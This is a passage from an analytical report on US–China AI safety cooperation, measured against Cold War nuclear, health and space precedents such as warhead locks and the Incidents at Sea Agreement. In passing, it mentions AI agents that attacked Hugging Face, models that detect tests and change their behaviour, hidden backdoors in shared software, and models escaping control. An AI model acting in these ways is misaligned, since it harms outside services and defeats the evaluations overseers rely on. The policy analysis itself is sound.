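Under the break-even rule, Beijing has a fairly good reason to help make American AI safer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were OpenAI's, and a safety method from a country that is already behind would probably do little to change who leads. A joint limit on capability would be harder for Beijing to accept, because it would preserve America's advantage. In Gan's example, the agreement without matched safety research lasts 18.9 months when both countries expect equal control after a race. If the leader expects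 60% of that control, the agreement lasts only 2.9 months, because the follower gains less by keeping to it.

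## Did safety cooperation on nuclear weapons survive rivalry?

Race models rely on invented numbers, but the United States has actually had to decide, several times, whether to help a rival keep its nuclear weapons safe. It told the Soviet Union about warhead locks in the 1960s and refused to help China with them 20 years later. Its laboratory exchanges with China collapsed within five years, while a much larger programme in the former Soviet Union lasted two decades. A 1972 naval agreement with the Soviet Union stayed in force after that country dissolved. On the whole, the arrangements that best withstood hostility revealed the least about how either side's weapons worked.

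### Locks on warheads

A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. Without the right code, a thief or rogue officer who has the weapon can't set off a nuclear explosion. The earliest were combination locks with three or four digits, and sometimes two people each held half of the code. Later versions sit deep inside the weapon and disable it if someone enters too many wrong codes or tries to bypass the lock. Separate devices protect against accidents such as a fire or a plane crash.

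American officials originally wanted the locks because allied forces had access to American nuclear weapons. American inspectors visiting NATO bases around 1960 found an allied aircraft ready to take off with American nuclear weapons on board and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot for trying to take off without permission, but Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

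According to the National Security Archive, a research centre that publishes declassified records, President Kennedy stopped sending weapons to NATO allies until plans for locks were under way. In June 1962, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those assigned to American forces. In March 1963, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) made the lock programme one of the government's most urgent.

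The United States told Moscow about the locks largely by discussing them in public. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described them at an arms control conference in Michigan, and the administration hoped that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. Accounts differ on how much more it shared. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) says that the United States shared "basic designs". The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who has studied the case most closely, documents only that it shared the general concept. That would have been enough to show Soviet engineers what such a lock was for, while the United States kept the codes, circuits and anti-tampering methods secret.

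It's hard to say what the disclosure achieved. Moscow already kept its warheads under tight central control, and might have developed locks without American prompting. Even the American armed forces resisted the locks at first, and didn't finish installing them until about 1976. Nothing ended this cooperation, because neither side had to do anything further.

China asked for more help, but the United States refused. In 1982 Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. His hosts asked for American help with the locks, and he took the request back to Washington. According to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026), the Department of Energy said the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

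The legal argument looks weak. The treaty forbids nuclear states to give anyone nuclear weapons or control over them, and to help states without nuclear weapons acquire them. A lock is not a weapon, and China already had nuclear weapons, having tested its first in 1964. American secrecy law may have been the larger obstacle, since a modern lock is part of a warhead's design. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, suggested in 1994 that Russia might have helped China with locks after the American refusal. If so, the refusal didn't keep the technology from China, and Washington lost a chance to build a relationship with the people responsible for Chinese warheads.

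### The US–China laboratory exchanges

Contacts between American and Chinese nuclear scientists grew out of the opening to China in the 1970s. The main go-between was Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai whose close ties to the weapons programme were little known at the time. In 1988 he brought five Chinese weapons scientists to Los Alamos, including Yu Min, often called the father of the Chinese hydrogen bomb. Two years later an American group visited Lop Nur. Three of its five members worked on foreign intelligence, and their hosts knew these three weren't weapons scientists.

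Both countries were learning about each other as well as cooperating. Agnew had already taken rock samples home from Lop Nur in 1982 for Los Alamos to analyse, because American experts wanted to know how the ground there carried shock waves. Hecker thinks the Chinese mainly wanted to learn how American laboratories organised their research.

The Soviet collapse gave the Americans a more urgent reason to visit. Hecker worried that China's nuclear material might be as poorly protected as Russia's, and in March 1994 he found safety and security practices "lax or non-existent" at a civilian nuclear institute in Beijing. He and his colleagues also concluded that Chinese warheads apparently lacked one-point safety. A weapon with one-point safety won't produce a significant nuclear explosion if its conventional explosive accidentally goes off at a single point. China seemed to rely on careful handling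 instead.

In July 1994 the US State Department approved exchanges between American and Chinese weapons laboratories. Six parts of the US government oversaw the programme, which the State Department initially limited to non-proliferation and the protection of nuclear material. The Americans shared methods for guarding and accounting for that material, monitoring sites and controlling exports. China's weapons scientists were particularly interested in making warheads safer, but the Americans withheld help with this. They had already turned down a Chinese request to visit the Nevada Test Site.

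These limits protected American secrets but cut off much of the Americans' contact with the people they most wanted to reach. Hu Side, the former head of China's weapons academy, later told Hecker that only about 100 of its roughly 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related subjects. The programme's biggest success was a week-long demonstration at a civilian institute in Beijing in June 1998, where the two countries showed Chinese officials how to combine protective technologies into a complete system.

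### How the Cox Report ended the exchanges

In 1998 the US House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles. The committee later widened its inquiry to espionage at the nuclear laboratories. A Chinese informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan in 1995 with evidence that China had detailed information on the W88, an advanced American submarine warhead. The committee concluded in January 1999 that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced nuclear weapons.

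In March the New York Times published a story alleging a breach at Los Alamos. Two days later the government announced that it had fired a scientist there, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage, though they persuaded a judge to keep him in solitary confinement. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him. The newspaper later acknowledged that its coverage had fallen short of its standards. By then Congress and government agencies were strongly discouraging contact with Chinese scientists, and Beijing had cut off the American weapons laboratories.

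The most careful assessment of China's espionage, by a panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, was less alarming than the Cox Report. It found that China had obtained classified American warhead information by spying, and that this had probably accelerated its work. But the panel thought China was more likely to have used the information in its own designs than to have copied American warheads. It also saw potential value in laboratory contacts, including for safety. Hecker, who ran Los Alamos at the time, has an obvious interest in defending those contacts, though his main point seems sound, since his account gives no evidence that the exchange programme itself leaked the W88 information.

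Attempts to restart the exchanges failed over the wording of a letter. In 2003 General Qian Shaojun, a senior official in China's weapons programme, wanted the US government to state that past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, the head of the American nuclear weapons agency, could get officials to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". Hu told Hecker that many people in China had believed the Cox Report, and that its accusations had humiliated the scientists who built the country's weapons. Neither George W. Bush's administration nor Barack Obama's put both statements in writing.

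Civilian cooperation did recover. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, China and the United States improved security at 11 facilities holding radioactive material, and in 2016 they opened a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing. Hecker believes these efforts made all Chinese nuclear sites safer, including military ones. But he isn't sure how much the military sites adopted, because the Americans had lost direct contact with them, so his broader claim is hard to check.

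Experts have kept some of the work going. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford programme on protection against nuclear and radiological terrorism that ran from 2014 to 2020. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, held an unofficial dialogue with Chinese experts at the training centre in July 2026. NTI (2026) acknowledges that competition between the two governments has derailed official engagement on nuclear security.

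### The Nunn–Lugar programme

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, its long-range nuclear weapons were spread across Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, whose new governments were very short of money. Two American senators, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, had just persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on reducing the danger. The resulting programme paid to dismantle missiles, move warheads safely and guard what remained, and it helped weapons scientists find civilian work.

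The United States supplied money, equipment and security methods, but not warhead designs. Russia accepted the help while keeping American visitors away from some of its most sensitive weapons sites.

By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had sent all their nuclear warheads to Russia. By 2012, according to a tally kept by Lugar's office, the programme had helped deactivate more than 7,600 strategic warheads and destroy about 900 intercontinental missiles and 33 ballistic missile submarines. This tally probably overstates the programme's effect, because arms control treaties and a lack of money would have forced Russia to retire some of these weapons anyway. But American help made the work faster and safer, and it's hard to see who else would have paid for it in the early 1990s.

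In October 2012 Russia announced that it wouldn't renew the agreement behind the programme. It was richer by then and no longer wanted to be treated as a recipient of aid. A narrower arrangement replaced the agreement in June 2013. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and relations with the United States broke down, Russia ended most of the remaining nuclear security work.

Nunn–Lugar is therefore weaker evidence about rivals than its results suggest. For most of the programme's life, Russia was poor and on fairly good terms with Washington. The programme had shrunk before the two countries became open adversaries again, and little of it survived that change. Its best lesson may be about timing, since the United States did the most valuable work during a few years when Moscow was willing to accept it.

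### Rules for ships and aircraft

American and Soviet warships used to harass each other routinely. In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Under it, their ships would keep well clear of each other, avoid mock attacks and use agreed signals to show what they were about to do. The two navies would also warn of dangerous exercises and meet every year to discuss what had gone wrong.

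The two navies shared only rules, signals and information about particular incidents, and neither had to reveal what its ships could do or where it planned to send them. Either side could usually see for itself when the other broke a rule. The annual talks continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when much other cooperation stopped. They didn't prevent every clash, and in February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea during a dispute over the right to pass through Soviet territorial waters. But the agreement lasted for the rest of the Cold War, and Russia inherited it.

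The American and Chinese arrangement has been less steady. The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998 created a forum for talks but set no rules. In 2001, a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near the island of Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. The two militaries adopted voluntary rules for encounters at sea in 2014 and for encounters in the air in 2015. China cancelled the talks in August 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, and they resumed in April 2024.

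The two militaries met under this agreement in Hawaii in May 2026 and again in Shanghai in November. At the second meeting, they reviewed how well they had followed the rules for encounters in 2026 and chose topics for 2027, Global Times (2026) reports, citing a statement from the Chinese navy. The report doesn't give the number of dangerous encounters, so it can't be used to judge whether the talks are working.

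Beijing is also cautious because it objects to American patrols near its coast, however safely their crews behave. American officials say their Chinese counterparts have compared safety rules for these patrols to giving seat belts to speeding drivers. American critics make the same risk compensation argument about helping Chinese AI developers.

| Case | What was shared | What was withheld | What it achieved | What ended it |
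|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locks, Soviet Union, 1962 | The general idea | Codes, circuits and protection against tampering | Uncertain | Nothing; it was a single disclosure |
| Locks, China, 1982 | Nothing | All technical help | Nothing | The American refusal |
| US–China laboratory exchanges, 1994–99 | Methods for protecting and tracking nuclear material | Help with warhead safety | A joint demonstration and a rare view of China's programme | The Cox Report |
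| Nunn–Lugar, 1991–2013 | Money, equipment and security methods | Warhead designs; access to some Russian sites | Help in deactivating over 7,600 warheads | Russia's refusal to renew it |
| Incidents at Sea, from 1972 | Rules, signals and reports of incidents | Ships' capabilities and plans | Regular talks throughout the Cold War | It outlived the Soviet Union |
| US–China maritime talks, from 1998 | Reports of incidents and, later, voluntary rules | Ships' capabilities and plans | Regular talks, with interruptions | Still running; China suspended them from 2022 to 2024 |

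### Ding's explanation

Ding, who teaches at George Washington University, asks in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) why the United States has helped some rivals with nuclear safety and security technology but not others. He argues that the technology itself makes a large difference. A shared interest in avoiding accidents can't fully explain the pattern, because that interest existed in every case.

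Some safety methods are simple enough to share as an idea. Once Soviet engineers knew that a weapon could have a coded lock, they could design one without American help. The United States could therefore share the concept with an enemy while revealing almost nothing about its own warheads.

Complex methods depend on **tacit knowledge**, the practical skill that people gain by doing a job and can't fully write down. An engineer may know from experience which part of a lock tends to fail, or how to fit the lock without making the weapon unreliable. To pass this on, experts have to meet, work on problems together and discuss particular designs. The state giving help may then reveal how its weapons work, and the state receiving it may reveal weaknesses in its arsenal. Governments are unlikely to accept these risks unless their scientists already trust each other from earlier, less sensitive work.

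Ding's theory therefore predicts that rivals can share simple methods even when relations are very poor, but will share complex ones only if their scientists have built trust. He tests it on American dealings with the Soviet Union in the 1960s, Russia and China in the 1990s, and Pakistan in the early 2000s.

The Soviet case fits because Washington shared a simple idea when hostility was high. Russia fits too. American and Soviet scientists had worked together in 1988 to measure each other's nuclear tests, and their laboratories cooperated closely after the Soviet collapse. In December 1994 the American and Russian governments agreed to exchange technical information on warhead safety and security. Pakistan is the opposite case. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States gave Pakistan equipment and training to protect its weapons, but not the locks used on American warheads. Pakistani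 officials also feared that American locks might contain a hidden switch that could disable their weapons.

China is the hardest case for the theory, because trust between scientists may have been necessary there but clearly wasn't enough. Ding can point out that by the 1980s the locks had become much more complex, and that China wanted practical help rather than an idea that had been public for 20 years. But scientific contacts with China weren't new by 1994. Hecker describes the exchange programme as the result of more than a decade of meetings, and his hosts in the weapons academy seem to have trusted him enough to discuss warhead safety. The State Department narrowed the agenda, and the Cox Report then ended the programme, even though the exchanges dealt with fairly simple ways of guarding material.

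Politics explains much of this difference. In the early 1990s Washington feared that a weak Russia would lose control of its weapons. With China, it worried more that the country would become stronger, spy on American laboratories or help Pakistan and North Korea with missiles and bombs. Russia was also technically far ahead of China. The United States had conducted 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, compared with 45 or 46 for China. Hecker says that American scientists could work with the Russians as peers, while China would clearly have more to learn. By the break-even rule, this meant Washington could lose more by helping China.

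Four cases are too few to separate the effects of complexity, trust and politics, especially since the same country made the sharing decision in all four. The Soviet case is also an easy test, because the United States gave up little. I think Ding's theory explains well why some help is difficult to give, but explains less well when governments will give it.

Hecker's account partly supports Ding's worry about tacit knowledge. He says that the most valuable things Chinese scientists learned in the United States were how to organise research, test computer models and link experiments to them. China later rebuilt its weapons academy along similar lines. Most of this knowledge came from universities and open research, so it doesn't show that the exchanges were a mistake, but ordinary professional contact can evidently teach a rival a great deal even when everyone protects the secrets.

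### Does model evaluation meet the same conditions?

People usually cite the warhead locks as a precedent because they made a rival safer without making its weapons more powerful. A lock changes who can use a warhead, but not how large its explosion is. Other kinds of nuclear safety were harder to separate from performance. Chinese scientists told Hecker in 1994 that they needed a few more nuclear tests for safety improvements. The tests of those years did help China adopt explosives that are less likely to go off by accident, but they also helped it develop the smaller, lighter warheads it would need to put several on one missile.

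Model evaluation lies between these two examples. Running a test doesn't make a model more capable, so in that respect evaluation resembles a lock or an inventory of nuclear material. But elicitation skills are useful to developers too, and developers can train models on a good set of automatically graded tasks. Some safety work improves performance more directly. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of training a model on human feedback, which makes it both better behaved and more useful.

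**Both sides already had nuclear weapons** when the United States described the locks on its own, so the disclosure couldn't turn the Soviet Union into a nuclear power. The same condition holds fairly well for AI, since the United States and China both build frontier models. But developers replace AI models within months, while a warhead stays much the same for years, and a method shared to test today's models could help a rival build the next ones. The condition will therefore need checking again with every new generation of models.

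Secrecy is a bigger problem for AI evaluations than it was for nuclear locks. McNaughton could describe a lock in public without helping anyone break it, but the questions in a bioweapons test are themselves hazardous. Bucknall and colleagues also point out that a partner could hide a backdoor in jointly built software, which is close to what Pakistan feared about American locks.

Ding's distinction is probably the most useful part of the analogy. General advice, such as giving a model many attempts before concluding that it lacks an ability, is easy to write down and publish, but skill at drawing out a model's abilities is much closer to tacit knowledge. If two hostile governments got different scores for the same model, they would struggle to tell whether the cause was the method, the model or an attempt to mislead.

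RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a cautious lesson from the locks, suggesting that the United States should probably avoid technical cooperation with China and concentrate on risk management procedures and incident reporting. This approach resembles the Incidents at Sea Agreement more than the locks, and the agreement's record supports it. But AI accidents are easier to hide than collisions between rival ships, because a company can conceal them inside its own laboratory. The 2024 US–Chinese statement on human control over nuclear weapons has a similar weakness, since neither side can easily check that the other is keeping to it.

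RAND also argues that later cooperation may depend on experts getting to know each other now. That is hard to do if talks avoid technical subjects altogether. The Chinese weapons scientists lost touch with Los Alamos partly because Washington allowed them to discuss only matters marginal to their work. Talks about procedures could build some trust between AI experts, but they may not bring in the people who test the models.

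The last important difference is incentives. A government wants locks on its own warheads whatever its rival does, because they protect it from thieves and from its own officers, and China asked for American help with them. An AI developer has less reason to welcome a test that could delay a profitable model. The American government also relies largely on companies to volunteer for such tests, whereas a government with nuclear weapons can install the locks itself. Tests for loss of control are most like the locks in this respect, because no developer gains from a model that escapes its control.

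## What do reactors, disease control and space add to the nuclear record?

Nuclear weapons are in some ways a poor comparison for AI, because governments own them and nobody sells them to customers. Reactors, vaccines and spacecraft are closer comparisons because they are dual-use technologies, with civilian uses and skills that overlap with weapons work. Rivals have shared safety measures in all three fields for years at a time.

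### The duty to report a reactor accident

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident two days later, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Five months after the explosion, states adopted a treaty that requires them to warn each other of such accidents.

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or probably will, and the release could cross a border and threaten safety in another country. It covers any reactor "wherever located", as well as fuel plants, waste sites and transport. The state responsible must "forthwith" tell the countries at risk and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) what happened, when and where. It must then send whatever it knows about the cause, the size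 and make-up of the release, the weather, radiation readings and the steps it is taking to protect people outside the site. The IAEA passes the warning on, and every state keeps a contact point open around the clock.

Almost none of the information on this list would help a competitor or an enemy. A state has to explain an accident's cause only as far as it affects the spread of radiation, so it can keep the reactor's design and operating records to itself. It can also supply information in confidence. Nuclear weapons aren't on the list of facilities covered, so a state can choose whether to report an accident with a warhead.

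The main weakness is that the state where the accident happens decides whether it is serious enough to report. The treaty sets no deadline in hours and provides for no inspectors or penalties. A dispute can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state can opt out of both when it joins. These light terms probably help explain why so many have joined. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties, four of which are international organisations.

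In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance found in spent reactor fuel. No country reported an accident. Scientists traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses spent fuel, but Russia denied responsibility. The levels in Europe were too low to endanger health, so Russia could have argued it had no duty to report even if the material was its own.

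Foreign detectors revealed both the Chernobyl accident and the 2017 radioactive release. AI accidents are easier to hide, so a similar duty to report them would depend much more on honesty. This matters for the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026.

The reporting system has worked better in war than its weak terms would suggest. Ukraine kept the IAEA informed about its reactors after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia plant, Europe's largest, in March, and the IAEA has kept staff there since September 2022. Other countries learn about the danger from these reports, but the reporting has not ended the occupation.

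### Peer review between operators

The companies that run reactors set up their own body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), in Moscow on 15 May 1989. Nuclear Engineering International's *Building on the past* describes the industry before Chernobyl as split along Cold War lines. WANO now has more than 125 members with over 460 reactors, and it has regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo.

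Its main tool is the peer review, in which experts from other companies visit a plant, observe how it operates and advise its managers on improvements. The company's chief executive then receives a score for the plant's performance. Members also report operating problems to a shared database and can request a team to help with a particular fault.

According to World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO*, all of this happens under a strict code of confidentiality, which the association considers essential to honest exchange. A plant manager is more likely to admit a mistake to another engineer than to a regulator or a newspaper. But confidentiality also means the public can't use the reviews to judge whether a plant is safe. Tepco, the Japanese operator, was a member when three of its reactors at Fukushima melted down in 2011, and WANO has since put more emphasis on accountability.

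WANO has also survived the war in Ukraine, at least as an organisation. In an interview with World Nuclear News' *In Quotes* that also covered events in Ukraine, its chief executive, Ingemar Engkvist, said that every commercial nuclear power operator was a member. Membership doesn't show how frank Russian and Western engineers still are with each other, and the confidentiality rules make that hard for outsiders to find out.

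Reactors show that rivals can share a good deal about safety when the rules let them keep designs private. Peer review goes much deeper than the treaty, probably because an operator gains little by withholding a safety lesson from a foreign plant. A Russian reactor doesn't usually compete with an American one for customers, and a disaster at either damages the whole industry. A disaster might also hurt AI companies collectively, through public anger or strict new laws. But they sell similar products to the same customers, so a visiting expert from a rival company could learn something valuable.

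### Smallpox vaccine and smallpox weapons

In May 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, asked the World Health Organization (WHO) to eradicate smallpox. His country had stopped the disease from spreading domestically by 1936 but still had hundreds of imported cases a year. Manela's *A Pox on Your Narrative* describes how the plan made little progress while the WHO concentrated on an American-backed campaign against malaria. President Lyndon Johnson decided to support the plan in 1965, when the Vietnam War was damaging America's image in poorer countries. The WHO began an "intensified" programme in 1967, when smallpox was still killing about two million people a year. The last natural case was in 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in May 1980.

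The Soviet Union provided most of the donated smallpox vaccine. *Smallpox Eradication*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts its contribution at 1.4 billion doses between 1958 and 1979. Much of this must have gone directly to individual countries, because the WHO's fund received far less. *Vaccination in the Intensified Programme*, part of the official WHO history (Fenner, Henderson and colleagues, 1988), records gifts of 465 million doses to the fund between 1967 and 1984, including 298 million from the Soviet Union and only 2.4 million from the United States.

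Another chapter of the history, *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, values American contributions from 1967 to 1979 at about $25 million and Soviet ones at $8.8 million. These figures understate the Soviet share, because the accounts valued vaccine at an average of $17 per thousand doses, about half what it cost to make in an industrialised country. The two governments also divided much of the work by region, so they could achieve a lot without working side by side. The United States supported nearly all of the campaign in western and central Africa, while the Soviet Union sent vaccine to India, Afghanistan and Burma.

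Independent testing of the vaccine is the closest parallel in this story to model evaluation. Every European producer that gave vaccine to the WHO, including the Soviet one, sent a sample of each batch to a reference laboratory in the Netherlands, which checked the producer's own results. A second laboratory, in Toronto, did the same for the Americas. In 1967 the two laboratories failed 47 of the 74 batches they tested from around the world. By 1973 they failed only 6%.

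A few Soviet vaccine batches failed before 1971. Donald Henderson, the American who ran the programme, raised this quietly with his Soviet counterparts, and quality improved after a thorough review of procedures. Some American batches were also too weak. Testing by a third country probably made these failures easier to accept, since neither superpower had to take the other's word for them.

The laboratories first had to agree on how to test. They measured a vaccine's strength by putting it on the membrane of a fertilised egg and counting the spots that grew. In one experiment, the same vaccine could look up to four times weaker when the eggs were a day younger than the standard 12 days. The WHO therefore fixed the age of the eggs and the size of the dose. AI testers need common methods for the same reason, though AI models, unlike vaccines, can detect a test and change their behaviour.

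The Soviet Union was expanding its biological weapons programme at the same time. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg 2014), the Communist leadership approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971. In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons. Britain had wanted on-site checks in the treaty, but the United States and the Soviet Union left them out. The convention came into force in March 1975, which made the whole Soviet programme illegal.

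The Soviet biological weapons programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, some under Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. In a major war, its reserve factories could have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year. According to Chas (2022), two senior defectors, Vladimir Pasechnik and Kanatjan Alibekov, later revealed that the military had developed virulent strains of smallpox and mass-produced the virus as a weapon. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Release of a Secret Soviet Smallpox Report* suggests that an open-air weapons test accidentally caused a 1971 smallpox outbreak in the Kazakh city of Aralsk, although a later commentary leaves open the possibility that the first patient caught the disease ashore.

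After Pasechnik defected in October 1989, British and American leaders and officials raised the programme with Moscow as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, but his successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992. Russia agreed that September to open its military sites, but talks on how to do so collapsed in 1996. American and European money got inspectors and scientists into the former Biopreparat sites, but three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

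Smallpox eradication, the most successful health project of the Cold War, did not restrain the Soviet military. It may have made smallpox more useful as a weapon, because countries stopped vaccinating once the disease was gone. But even if Washington had known about the Soviet smallpox weapons programme, refusing to cooperate on eradication would have been a poor response, because the United States was spending $15–20 million a year to keep smallpox out and millions of people were dying elsewhere. The foreign help to the weapons programme that Leitenberg identifies came mainly from American publications about biological weapons, which were unrelated to eradication. American officials who find Chinese experts helpful on AI safety should likewise infer very little from the experts' conduct about what the Chinese military is doing with AI.

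### How US–China health cooperation shrank

Cooperation between American and Chinese health agencies expanded after the SARS epidemic of 2003. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) helped China build its national influenza surveillance system, train field epidemiologists and respond to the H7N9 strain of bird flu. Both countries had an interest in catching outbreaks early, and neither had to reveal anything about weapons.

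The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began to reduce its staff in China before the pandemic. Reuters' *US slashed CDC staff inside China prior to coronavirus outbreak* found that the number fell from about 47 in January 2017 to about 14. PolitiFact counts eight Americans and 39 Chinese before the cuts, and three Americans and 11 Chinese after. The staff shrank partly because funds that Congress had provided after the 2014 Ebola outbreak ran out in 2019. An American epidemiologist who worked inside China's disease control agency also left in July 2019, according to Reuters' *Trump administration axed CDC expert job in China months before coronavirus outbreak*.

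It isn't clear that these people would have given Washington an earlier warning of COVID-19. A former head of the CDC thought they might have, but Chinese officials could have kept important information from them. The cuts certainly left the United States with fewer people who knew their Chinese colleagues well enough to phone them.

The pandemic further damaged health cooperation between the United States and China. The South China Morning Post opinion article *Why US-China health and drugs cooperation must top Trump-Xi agenda* says that the two governments held no high-level meetings on public health between 2017 and 2024. In an interview for the Hoover Institution's *China's Pandemic Legacy* (2025), the health policy scholar Yanzhong Huang argues that mistrust and the unresolved dispute over the origins of COVID-19 have effectively frozen official cooperation.

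Some working-level contact continues, so "frozen" is a little too strong. China CDC (2026) reported a cordial meeting with departing American staff in May 2026, and the American agency still helps with epidemiology training. Xinhua's *Sino-US collaboration in health sciences benefits the world* (2026) cites an American think tank's finding that joint research papers have increased in several fields over ten years. But Xinhua is a state news agency with a reason to stress good news, and joint papers on liver disease cannot replace early warning of an outbreak.

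The decline complicates the lesson of smallpox, because a shared danger and fairly harmless information weren't enough to protect health cooperation from budget cuts and blame. The smallpox campaign had a budget and staff at the WHO, and both superpowers wanted credit for its success. The American health office in Beijing had fewer defenders and was easy to cut in a year when nothing seemed to be going wrong.

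### Docking with a rival

American and Soviet spacecraft first docked in orbit on 17 July 1975, during the Apollo–Soyuz mission, which President Richard Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had agreed to in May 1972. Existing docking systems needed a probe on one craft and a matching socket on the other. Engineers from the two countries designed a new system in which either craft could play the active part. They had to agree on the dimensions, forces and procedures where the two halves met, but each country could build its own half and keep most of its spacecraft's design private.

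The air inside the two craft was a harder problem, because Apollo used pure oxygen at about a third of sea-level pressure, while Soyuz used ordinary air at about sea-level pressure. A cosmonaut who moved straight from Soyuz into Apollo could have suffered decompression sickness, the illness that affects divers who surface too fast. The Americans built an airlock to go between the craft, and the Soviets lowered the pressure in Soyuz before the crews visited each other.

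NASA also needed to know whether Soyuz was safe. Three cosmonauts had died in June 1971 when a valve opened and let the air out of their capsule, and the Soviets explained the failure to NASA's engineers. They also told NASA about a failed Soyuz launch in April 1975, three months before the joint flight. Moscow was usually secretive about accidents, but this time American lives depended on its hardware and it wanted the mission to go ahead. The project had no immediate successor because relations worsened later in the decade, but a later version of its docking system joined the American space shuttle to the Russian station Mir in 1995.

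Congress has made anything similar with China very difficult. Frank Wolf, a Republican who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for NASA's budget, added a restriction to a spending law in April 2011, and Congress has repeated it in later ones. The restriction, known as the **Wolf Amendment**, bars NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China or Chinese companies unless Congress specifically authorises it. Later versions let NASA go ahead if it certifies that the work won't transfer sensitive technology or involve officials with a direct role in human rights abuses. The ban doesn't cover work that includes several other countries.

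The amendment hasn't prevented all safety cooperation. In 2021 NASA and the Chinese space agency exchanged data on the orbits of their spacecraft around Mars to reduce the risk of a collision. Each side could share a position without explaining how its craft worked. The amendment also didn't stop China from building its own space station, which it began to assemble in orbit the same year. Supporters can fairly reply that the aim was to avoid helping China, and that China might have advanced faster with American partners.

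Cooperation with Russia on the International Space Station has lasted better. After the invasion of Ukraine, Dmitry Rogozin, the head of the Russian space agency, threatened to end the partnership. But in July 2022 the agency and NASA agreed to keep carrying each other's crew members, and Russia later committed to the station until 2028. The Russian section provides most of the thrust that keeps the station in orbit, and the American section provides much of the electricity, so neither government could have left without endangering its own crew and equipment.

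That dependence probably did more than goodwill to save the partnership. Rivals are more likely to keep cooperating on safety when stopping would quickly hurt them both. The United States and China share no such machine in AI, so if they stopped exchanging test results, every laboratory in both countries could carry on as before.

### The precedents compared

| Case | Can safety be separated from performance? | Means of checking | Shared exposure to accidents | Political protection |
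|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warhead locks, Soviet Union | Yes, as a general idea | None | High | Hardly needed, for a single disclosure |
| Warhead locks, China | Less easily; China wanted practical help | None | High | None; Washington refused |
| US–China laboratory exchanges | Yes for guarding material, less so for warheads | Visits to selected sites | Moderate | Weak |
| Nunn–Lugar | Mostly | Visits, with some sites closed | High | Strong in the 1990s, weak by 2012 |
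| Incidents at Sea | Yes | Each navy could watch the other | High | Strong; regular talks between navies |
| US–China maritime talks | Yes | Each military can watch the other | High | Uneven; China has suspended them |
| Nuclear accident notification | Yes | Foreign radiation detectors | High near borders | Strong; a treaty that costs little |
| WANO | Mostly | Confidential peer reviews | High for the industry's reputation | Fairly strong; companies run it |
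| Smallpox eradication | Yes for vaccine, less so for work on the virus | Outside tests of vaccine; none of weapons work | High | Strong; the WHO ran it |
| US–China health cooperation | Mostly | Joint work, if the host allows it | High | Weak |
| Apollo–Soyuz | Mostly, through a shared docking system | Joint tests | High for both crews | Strong, but for one mission |
| International Space Station | Only partly | Daily joint operations | Very high | Strong; each side needs the other |
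| NASA and China since 2011 | Yes for orbital data, less so for spacecraft | Tracking from the ground | Moderate | Weak; the law restricts contact |

Political protection seems to distinguish the lasting arrangements from the fragile ones better than the other columns. Health cooperation with China scores well on separability and shared exposure but shrank, while the space station lasted despite scoring lowest on separability. This partly supports the doubt about Ding's theory, which puts more weight on the technology itself. But the political protection column is also the least reliable, because it is easy to call an arrangement well protected after seeing that it survived.

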